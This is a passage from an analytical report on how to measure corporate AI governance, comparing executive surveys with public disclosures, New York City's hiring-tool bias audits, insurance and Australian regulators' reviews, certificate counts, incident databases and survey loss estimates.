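EY found that 98% of large US public companies have a formal AI governance policy, which seems impossible to reconcile with a public record in which 13% align with a framework. The next table compares EY's figure with the closest figures from public documents.

| Figure | Companies covered | Stage of adoption | What a company needed to count |
|---|---|---|---|
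| 98%, EY survey | US public companies worth over $1 billion | Written policy | A senior AI decision-maker's answer |
| 71%, Saeri and colleagues | World's 100 largest | Any | A public mention of any measure |
| 43.7%, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 mostly large companies worldwide | Written policy | A public AI strategy or guidelines |
| 43%, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | US companies that file a 10-K | None | A mention of AI among its risk factors |
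| 38%, Fowler | Companies in the Americas, from a set of 1,000 | Written policy | A published AI policy |
| 32%, Aldridge and Krawciw | 75 large US money managers that disclose AI use | Written policy | A policy mentioned in Form ADV |
| 13%, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 mostly large companies worldwide | Written policy tied to a named framework | A public statement of alignment |

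Much of the 85-point gap between 98% and 13% comes from what each figure counts. A company can have a thorough policy that follows no outside framework. Among the same 2,972 companies, counting strategies and guidelines instead raises the 13% to 43.7% and narrows the gap by 31 points.

The two sources also cover different companies. EY surveyed only the United States, while about four in ten places in the other dataset were intended for emerging markets. Companies worth $50 billion or more were nearly twice as likely to have a public AI strategy as those worth less than $2 billion. EY's survey left out companies with no senior AI decision-maker, while a search of public documents includes them. But these differences can't explain most of the remaining gap, because the 38% for companies in the Americas is no higher than the worldwide figure.

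The remaining difference is between having a policy and publishing it. If 90% of the companies in the Americas had a policy, the 38% would mean that about four in ten of those published it. That is quite believable, since many AI policies are instructions to staff about which tools they may use and what data they may enter, which companies rarely publish. No figure in the table shows that a company lacks a policy, so none directly contradicts EY.

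EY's 98% figure is probably still too high. Respondents may have counted a draft, or a general technology policy with a paragraph on AI. The best available check is the US regulators' questionnaire, in which nearly 92% of health insurers reported governance principles. Insurers are closely supervised, but their answers suggest that rates above 80% are realistic for large companies when they are asked only whether a document exists. On that basis, the real conflict between EY's figure and the public record is probably no more than 10 or 15 percentage points.

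The public record conflicts much more with the way people use the 98%, as evidence that nearly all large companies manage their AI risks. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 29 mention no measures, and the other 71 seldom connect their measures to a risk. The 29 may have measures they don't disclose, but secrecy is a weaker explanation for the 71, because they had already chosen to describe what they do.

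EY could estimate how much of the gap between survey answers and public disclosures comes from companies that have AI policies but don't disclose them. Its Center for Board Matters already reviews what the Fortune 100 disclose about board oversight of AI, as in *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025). If respondents to its next survey agreed, EY could compare each company's answers with that company's filings. When a company reported a policy but had published nothing about it, EY could ask for the policy's date and the name of the body that approved it.

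## Audits and inspections

With the right access, an auditor can check a company's claims by reading the documents behind them, pulling records from the company's systems, rerunning tests and questioning the staff responsible for controls. This avoids the main weaknesses of surveys, which are that respondents may not know the answer or may not want to give it. But many audits only review documents, and documents leave out much of what matters.

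### Paper checks and working checks

Accountants distinguish between a control's design and its operation. The bank in the earlier example requires underwriters to log every override of the loan model's score. To check the design, an auditor reads the policy and considers whether such a log would expose underwriters who override too often. To check the operation, the auditor samples loans where the final decision differed from the score and looks for each one in the log. The sample has to come from the lending system, because the log contains only the overrides that somebody recorded.

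| Control at the bank | What a survey records | What a paper check looks for | What a working check looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the loan model for bias | A manager's "yes" | A policy that requires yearly tests | The test data and results, which the auditor reruns |
| Logging overrides | A manager's "yes" | A procedure for recording them | Overrides that are missing from the log |
| Power to withdraw a model | A manager's "yes" | The committee's written authority | Minutes of a meeting at which the committee restricted or withdrew a model |

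Checks of whether a control works usually rely on samples. If underwriters left 10% of overrides out of the log, a random sample of 25 overrides would miss the problem about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). If they left out 2%, it would miss the problem about 60% of the time. A clean result from 25 cases is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect but weak evidence against occasional lapses.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

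New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented case of compulsory AI audits. The City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that employers may use automated employment decision tools only if they ensure that a bias audit has been done and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

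The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%), the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply.

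The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers that use the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

### Why a missing audit doesn't reveal a breach

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the hiring tool. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

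The 95% of employers with no visible audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and withheld it, or posted it where the students didn't look. Some of these are breaches and others are legal, and an outsider can't tell which applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

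In the study, 18 of the 391 employers followed the posting rule. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

The researchers also emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had missed. The sample came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

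Lawyers who advise employers gave a similar account in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*. One said several clients had set audits aside after the city's final rules clarified which tools the law covered in April 2023, reasoning that people had enough say in their hiring decisions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had stopped using the tools, and counted around 25 companies with audits more than a year after the law took effect.

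In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covers and then declined to post the audits. Withholding an audit with poor results can make financial sense, because fines for a single violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while the audit could help a rejected applicant win a much larger lawsuit.

A personnel director at one of these companies could truthfully tell a pollster that an independent auditor had tested its hiring tool for bias, even though no public record would support the claim. An anonymous survey might therefore be more accurate here than a search of company websites, if respondents know what their company has commissioned.

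### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

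Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 issues concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The article appears on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so the firm's customers have an interest in how strictly the city reads them.

The city's review procedure explains much of the difference. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Although the review was called an inspection, it apparently involved little more than a quick look at each document.

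The 17 are potential violations, and DLA Piper and Timko and Schmidt don't say how many companies they involve. They could come from 17 companies or from a handful with several problems each, so they don't show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. The city agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to commit to fully investigating all 17. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city had caught 6% of the violations. If only five were real, including the city's one, it had caught 20%. In either case, a clean report from the city agency would have been very weak evidence that companies were complying.

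Both sets of officials also examined an unusually compliant group. The 32 employers came from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that listed employers with published audits, so an employer that had ignored the law entirely could not have been included.

The state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the right agency. If real callers fared no better, the agency received only about a quarter of the complaints made through 311, so the low number of complaints is not evidence that employers were complying. The agency accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full, but it refused to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

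### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also cite an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of this software wouldn't meet the law's definition, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

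About three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data. Some test data was close to useless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so an audit of them will rarely find a problem, however biased the tool is.

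Employers that use the same software may also pool their data. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, apparently because the reports relied on the same underlying analysis.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left some applicants out of the calculation because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assigning all the excluded applicants to one group, first as if the tool had rejected them all and then as if it had selected them all.

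For example, suppose a tool selected 300 of 1,000 women and 32% of men, and that the sex of another 500 applicants is unknown.

- Reported impact ratio for women: 0.30/0.32 = 0.94
- If all 500 were women whom the tool rejected: (300/1,500)/0.32 = 0.63
- If all 500 were women whom it selected: (800/1,500)/0.32 = 1.67

The true figure could lie between 0.63 and 1.67, which is too wide a range to show whether the tool favours men. With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that its assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

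Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, whereas Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386 (2.3%). The figures differ partly because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. A reader who compared the two percentages directly would wrongly conclude that hiring tools had become far more biased.

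Some employers, vendors and auditors described their results more favourably than the data allowed. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had marked anything as failed, though employers may have chosen not to publish failures. A company with one of these audits would answer "yes" if a survey asked about independent bias testing.

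Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but found 2024 successors for only 13 of them. In the other 12 cases, the employer may have broken the law by not repeating the audit, stopped using the tool, or posted a new audit that the researchers missed.

### Insurance regulators ask for page numbers

A regulator with examination powers can avoid some of these problems. US insurance regulators, who had earlier sent questionnaires to health insurers, spent much of 2026 piloting a more demanding set of questions, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that 12 states took part. Some used the supplement in examinations they had already scheduled, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Regulators use it to gather evidence, and it doesn't result in a certificate or a rating.

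NAIC's (2026) draft for a meeting on 31 August 2026 has four parts. In the first, insurers count their AI systems in each business area, such as underwriting, claims and fraud. Generalised linear models have their own column, which removes an inconsistency in the earlier questionnaires. The second part covers the company's AI governance programme, and the last two cover high-risk models and the data behind them.

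In the checklist version of the second part, the company gives the date it adopted its written programme, then the title and page number of the document that covers each listed procedure, such as assessing the risk of harm to consumers and training staff. An executive answering a survey can say from memory that the company has a policy, but in the examination somebody has to find the page, or explain the procedure in writing if no document covers it.

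The insurer still has some control over the scope, because a regulator can either set the threshold above which a model counts as material or accept the insurer's own. An insurer that chose a high threshold could leave out most of its models, much as a New York employer can decide that its hiring tool isn't covered. But the insurer, unlike the employer, would have to explain its choice to a regulator that could reject it.

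A page number also shows only that a document exists. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the regulators in August 2026 that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. If monitoring shows that a model has become less accurate, he would look for a response, such as a new threshold or more human review. He regards a dashboard that never leads to change as weak evidence. He would also expect a company to give an example of someone who challenged an AI system's result, changed it or stopped the process.

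Imsirovic said that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He hears most of this in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation. AM Best doesn't collect such information formally, so this is one analyst's impression. But it is hard to reconcile with the nearly 92% of health insurers that reported having governance principles, unless many of them haven't yet turned those principles into written procedures.

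Before the pilot began, trade groups complained that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, and that companies could face penalties for negative findings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Regulators will keep the answers confidential, as with the earlier questionnaires, so outsiders will learn how common a control is only if the states publish totals.

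### Reviews by Australian supervisors

Supervisors can also compare a company's rules with a list of what its AI does. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, reviewed 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. It analysed 624 uses of AI that were in operation or development in December 2023, then met 12 of the firms in June 2024 (ASIC, 2024).

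The list is useful even before anyone examines the controls. It averages 27 AI uses per firm, so an executive asked in a survey whether the firm tests its AI has to give one answer for all of them.

ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) reports that AI governance lagged behind AI use at two of the 23 firms, while some others were updating their governance as they expanded their use. ASIC expected gaps to widen, because 57% of the uses were less than two years old or still in development and 61% of the firms planned to use more AI within a year. The low number of lagging firms offers limited reassurance, because the firms supplied the information and ASIC met only about half of them.

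A second supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), was more critical. APRA, which oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large institutions in late 2025 and then wrote to the whole industry about common weaknesses (APRA, 2026). According to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* (2026), APRA said that governance and risk management were not keeping pace with AI adoption, and threatened enforcement action against firms that didn't close the gaps.

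APRA also criticised firms for relying on "point in time and sample-based assurance methods" to check their own AI, which it considers unsuitable for models that learn and degrade. A bank might test its customer chatbot in March, and the vendor might replace the underlying model in June. The bank could still tell a survey in September that it had tested the chatbot within the past year, and an auditor who asked only for the latest test report would confirm this.

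These reviews are most useful for learning what goes wrong at firms that would probably describe their governance as sound. They don't show that governance deteriorated between 2024 and 2026, since the two supervisors chose different firms and asked different questions. A list of common weaknesses also doesn't show what share of firms has each one.

### Counting certificates

Certification bodies keep records of the certificates they issue, which provide a different check on surveys. For ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, an auditor first reviews the company's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. The auditor returns each year, and the company must renew the certificate after three years. ISO also runs an annual survey of certification bodies that counts valid certificates for its main management standards. A forecaster can compare the number of certificates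 a survey claim implies with the number certifiers could plausibly have issued.

About a third of the Australian organisations in Fifth Quadrant's 2025 sample claimed to have the ISO standard, but company disclosures suggested that most of them had no certificate. Certificate numbers also suggest this. Australia has roughly 65,000 businesses with at least 20 staff. Even if only a third of them used AI, the survey would represent about 22,000 businesses, and around 7,000 would have the standard. Companies worldwide held about 71,500 certificates for ISO's information security standard in 2022, 17 years after its publication. Australian businesses would have needed to obtain a tenth of that number within 18 months.

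Certificate counts can also be used to check companies' plans. If 20% of companies in a 2026 survey say they will seek certification within a year, the number of certificates should rise accordingly by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, readers can give less weight to the plans reported in the next survey.

Certificate counts are also flawed, because one certificate can cover a single department or many offices, and the total depends on which certifiers report. The worldwide count for the information security standard fell by about a third in 2023, to around 48,700, largely because figures from China dropped out. Few of the missing certificates had lapsed. Counts also miss companies that have good controls but never sought a certificate, so they give a minimum for the use of the standard and a poor estimate of working controls.

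### EY's figure on assurance reviews

EY's September 2026 survey reported that 92% of formal assurance reviews of AI had found problems. The figure is based on what executives at large US companies told EY about reviews at their own companies. EY didn't inspect anything for it. Grant Thornton's figure on confidence in passing an audit also comes from survey answers.

The 92% is plausible, since a competent reviewer can find something to improve at almost any company. But the figure doesn't show how serious the problems were, and respondents could have counted anything from a missing signature to a model that discriminated. Companies may also order reviews of the systems they already worry about.

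The two reviews in New York show how much the percentage of reviews that find problems depends on the reviewer. The figure reflects both the companies' conduct and the reviewers' thoroughness, and readers can't separate the two without knowing what the reviewers did.

### Who gets inspected and who pays

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble or where someone has complained, so their results don't represent companies in general. Suppose a regulator supervises 1,000 firms, inspects the 50 it considers riskiest and finds that 30 of them (60%) lack working controls. If 20% of the other 950 lack them, the rate across all 1,000 firms is 22%. The regulator could estimate that rate directly only by inspecting a random sample, and supervisors rarely have the staff to inspect many firms that seem safe.

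Audits can be narrow in what they examine as well as in which firms they cover. Auditors under Local Law 144 look at sex, race and ethnicity, but not at age or disability, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues point out that this often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Auditors also can't examine systems they don't know about. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), which covers a separate state audit of the city government's own AI, says the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use.

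Another source of bias is that employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed how much this can matter in an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

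For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Software bias is harder to measure than smoke, so the effect on AI audits could be smaller or larger. New York could test this by collecting a fee from employers and assigning auditors to a random half of them.

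## Incident records and reported losses

An audit can show whether a company's controls work, but not how much harm they prevent. Evidence on harm comes mainly from public databases of reported AI failures and from surveys that ask executives about incidents and their cost. A rising count or a large loss does not by itself show that companies manage AI badly, though readers often take it that way. Showing that would require information that hardly anyone collects.

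### How an event gets into a database

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a link to a report, usually a news article, of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors decide whether the event qualifies and group all the reports about it under one number. The OECD runs a similar collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and group news articles.

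Both collections therefore depend on what journalists notice. A reporter can easily learn that a chatbot insulted a customer, because the customer posts the conversation online. The bank's loan model from the earlier example could reject hundreds of creditworthy applicants without any press coverage, because applicants don't know the decisions on other applications. Well-known companies and unusual failures also attract more coverage than small firms and routine errors.

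Entries in the database can represent very different amounts of harm. A single entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits case, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. A scam in which a cloned voice deceives one person can also have its own entry. Many recent entries describe harm caused by fraudsters, so they provide little evidence about how companies manage their own AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that scams and other criminal uses of AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

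### From 233 incidents to 362

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, has taken its incident counts from the AI Incident Database. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite the 2026 edition for 362 incidents in 2025, which they call a 56.4% increase from 233 in 2024. The correct figure is 55.4% (129/233). The previous edition gave 56.4% as the rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi probably combined the new counts with the old percentage, although a one-digit typo would produce the same error.

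A one-point error matters little, but it suggests that writers copy such figures without recalculating them. Other copying errors are larger or change the meaning. EY estimated that the 975 respondents to its second 2025 survey had lost $4.3 billion in total from AI-related risks, and Cybersecurity Dive repeated this correctly. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) gave the total as $4.4 billion, apparently confusing it with the average loss of $4.4 million.

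Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also write, citing a survey from March 2026, that 64% of companies with billion-dollar revenues lost more than $1 million through "AI system failures". Five months earlier, EY had published the same percentage for companies of the same size, but for losses from "AI-related risks", of which the most common was non-compliance with AI regulations. This is probably the same result, in which case Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have described losses from regulatory non-compliance as losses from system failures.

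The counts can also change after publication. The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023, but the next year's edition gave 149, apparently because editors had added older events. The reported 56.4% rise in 2024 therefore comes from comparing a first count for that year with a more complete one for 2023. Comparing the first published figure for each year, 123 and 233, gives a rise of 89%.

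Even if the reported rise in incidents is correct, it can't show that companies have become worse at managing AI, because nobody counts the AI systems in use. The share of US firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's older question, grew by roughly 60% in the year to September 2025. That growth alone could produce a rise in incidents of about the size reported. The comparison is rough, because the database covers the whole world and many entries don't involve a company's own use of AI.

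The same difficulty will affect the 2026 count. Saeri and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that AI use among US companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. If incidents grew at the same rate, they would rise by about a quarter even if no company became more careless. Saeri and colleagues also warn that AI systems are changing too quickly for past incidents to predict future harm well.

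### Why a careful company records more incidents

A company that looks harder for failures finds more of them, which makes its records look worse. For example, if two lenders are the same size and use the same number of AI systems, but only one tests and monitors them properly, that lender may record more failures.

| | Well-run lender | Badly run lender |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a year | 20 | 60 |
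| Share of failures the lender detects | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents on record | 18 | 6 |
| Failures the lender missed | 2 | 54 |

The well-run lender has a third as many failures as the badly run one but records three times as many incidents, because its advantage in detecting failures (nine to one) is greater than its advantage in avoiding them (three to one). If the badly run lender detected 40% of its failures, it would record 24 incidents, more than the well-run lender, and the ranking would be correct. An outsider who sees only the records can't tell which situation applies.

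Press reports could give the opposite ranking. If journalists heard about one in 20 of the failures each lender missed, they would publish roughly three stories on the badly run lender and probably none on the other. A survey and a public database could therefore rank the same two companies differently.

Car crash reporting is a real example. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Its first data release, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers. The regulator also had no figures for miles driven with each system, and it warned against using the data to compare manufacturers.

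In EY's 2025 survey, 67% of respondents in Singapore reported biased outputs, compared with 53% worldwide. EY attributes the higher rates of reported risk in Singapore partly to regulatory pressure, which it says makes companies "especially vigilant" in identifying and reporting problems. However, the 30 respondents in Singapore are too few to establish a 14-point gap.

Some survey questions can detect AI errors only at companies that audit their AI. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. The other 74% may include both companies with clean audits and companies that never audited their AI.

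A better measure would be the share of known failures that outsiders found first. In the example, if customers reported one in ten of the failures that each lender missed, outsiders would have found nearly half of the known failures at the badly run lender and about 1% at the well-run one.

### What executives report

Surveys that ask about incidents produce even more varied figures than surveys about policies. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 80% of executives in Europe and the Middle East had seen an AI incident reach the board or senior leadership. That figure is based on 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 staff, according to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026).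 EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 45% of executives at technology companies knew of or suspected a leak of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools.

| Figure | Base | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% lost money from AI-related risks; 64% lost more than $1 million (EY, 2025) | 975 senior executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | The median loss and how the losses spread across companies |
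| 36% had an incident with material negative effects (Neely, on EY's September 2026 survey) | Either all 202 respondents or the 184 or so whose companies were piloting or deploying AI agents | What counted as material, and over what period |
| 45% had a confirmed or suspected data leak (EY, March 2026) | 500 leaders at technology companies with at least 5,000 staff | How many of the leaks were confirmed |
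| 80% saw an incident reach the board or senior leadership (IBM, October 2026) | 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | How serious the incidents were |
| 99% had a problem or near miss with an AI agent (EY, December 2026) | 1,754 business and government leaders | How many were near misses |

In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported losses from AI-related risks, so reporting a loss doesn't distinguish well-managed companies from badly managed ones. The survey also defines these risks broadly. The most common included non-compliance with AI regulations, named by 57% of respondents, and harm to sustainability goals, named by 55%, neither of which requires an AI system to malfunction. The average loss of $4.4 million is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for every company in the sample.

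The 99% for AI agents includes any near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene or put something right. A near miss that staff caught in time is evidence that a control worked. An incident can reach the board only if the company has a way to pass bad news upwards, so IBM's 80% partly reflects good internal reporting. According to Nordqvist, 40% of the organisations where this happened changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. The others may have ignored the problem, or they may have repaired the system and found nothing wrong with the policy.

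The 45% figure for data leaks includes suspected leaks. If a third of that group had confirmed a leak, the confirmed rate would be 15%. A company that can see its staff pasting customer records into a public chatbot will also suspect more leaks than one that can't.

In EY's survey, companies that had lost more than $10 million reported having 4.5 of ten correct controls in place on average, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less. Companies with more controls should detect more of their losses, which would produce the opposite pattern, so the true difference might be larger. But one executive again supplied both answers for each company, so optimism alone could explain the result. EY also doesn't say whether it adjusted for company size or how much AI each company used, both of which could affect losses.

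### The 68% of breached organisations without a policy

IBM's 2026 breach study found that 68% of 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach, had no finished AI governance policy. To learn whether a policy makes a breach less likely, a reader would also need the same figure for similar organisations that had not been breached.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach and 68 of those 100 have no finished policy. The next table shows how the risk of a breach for companies with and without a finished policy depends on how many of the 1,000 have none.

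| Unbreached companies without a finished policy | Breach rate without a finished policy | Breach rate with one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 7% |
| 68% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 9% | 15% |

The same 68% could mean that policies halve the risk, that they make no difference, or that companies with policies face a higher risk. The last could happen if the companies that use AI most are both more likely to write a policy and more exposed to attack.

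Taking the missing figure from another survey doesn't solve the problem. In EY's September 2026 survey, only 2% of large US companies lacked a formal policy. With 2% in the first column, companies without a policy would have a 79% chance of a breach and the others less than 4%. This absurd result comes from combining two surveys with different respondents and different definitions of a policy.

Many of the breaches may also have had little to do with AI. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that 21% involved an organisation's own AI models, while 43% of the breached organisations had incidents involving AI tools that staff used without approval. An AI policy would have done little to stop someone from using a stolen password to enter an ordinary database.

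Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also write that 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls (limits on who or what can use a system). Missing controls are a more plausible cause of a breach than a missing policy, but again there is no comparison group. If "AI-related" refers to the 21%, the 92% is based on only about 126 organisations.

### How a few answers can make up most of the losses

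Estimates of total losses have a further weakness, which the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley examined for online crime in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so a survey of typical victims includes very few of them. Respondents can't report a loss below zero but can report one of any size, so small understatements can't cancel one huge exaggeration.

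For example, suppose 100 companies answer a survey about AI losses:

- 90 companies lost $100,000 each, or $9 million together
- nine companies lost $2 million each, or $18 million together
- one company lost $73 million

Reported losses total $100 million and average $1 million per company, but one respondent accounts for 73% of the total. If that respondent included a $70 million fine unrelated to AI, the correct total is $30 million and the correct average is $300,000. The median loss is $100,000 in both cases.

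One or two answers can distort the estimates of even careful surveys. Florêncio and Herley describe a 1983 survey by the US Federal Reserve in which one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion to the estimate of American household wealth. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers out of nearly 5,000. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of total losses, tripling it.

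Scaling a survey up to a whole population magnifies the error. Schneier's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* quotes an example in which 5,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, so one false claim of $25,000 adds $1 billion to the national estimate. EY's $4.3 billion total avoids this problem because it covers only the 975 respondents, but it adds no information beyond the average, since it is simply 975 × $4.4 million.

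Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the average with the median, and discarding estimates reported without a median or another measure of concentration. In a 2007 survey of phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or bank details), the average loss was $857 and the median was $200. They calculate that, at this level of inequality, 1% of victims would bear about 59% of the losses.

EY published no median, but 64% of respondents lost more than $1 million, so the median must be above $1 million. The average, about $4.4 million, is therefore less than 4.4 times the median. For US household wealth the ratio is about 4.1, and Florêncio and Herley consider it essential at that level to sample the richest households separately. EY's losses may be less concentrated than household wealth, so this warning doesn't prove that one or two answers produced the $4.3 billion.

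EY's average has a different weak point. EY compares companies that lost more than $10 million with companies that lost $1 million or less, which suggests that respondents chose from ranges and that EY assigned a value to each range. This would prevent one wild answer from ruining the total, but the top range has no upper limit. The following split is invented, although it reproduces EY's average:

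- 1% lost nothing
- 35% lost up to $1 million, valued at $0.5 million each
- 44% lost between $1 million and $10 million, valued at $5 million each
- 20% lost more than $10 million, valued at $10 million each

The average loss among companies that reported one is $4.4 million. If the companies in the top range had lost $30 million each, the average would be $8.5 million and the total would exceed $8 billion. EY calls its estimate conservative, which would be consistent with using a low value for the top range. But executives may have guessed the losses or counted costs that AI didn't cause, so the true total could also be much lower.

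### Who has to report incidents

Compulsory reporting could replace executives' memories with dated records, but as of late 2026 the main AI laws apply it to very few companies. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that only the largest models exceed. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of essential infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports.

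Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and developers must normally report them within 15 days. The public can't obtain the reports through freedom of information requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The summaries will cover a handful of developers and won't show how banks or retailers manage AI.

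The EU rule most relevant to ordinary companies will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that builds its own loan model will count as its provider. It will have to report a model that illegally discriminates against one ethnic group, but probably not one that refuses creditworthy applicants from every group at the same rate.

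Most companies will remain outside these rules even after 2027, because most business uses of AI, such as marketing, stock control and ordinary customer chatbots, aren't on the high-risk list. Saeri and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't require companies to report which AI risks they face. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Older laws cover some of the consequences of such incidents, such as leaks of personal data, but a company can often comply with them without mentioning that AI was involved.

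## How to weight the evidence: a method for policymakers and forecasters

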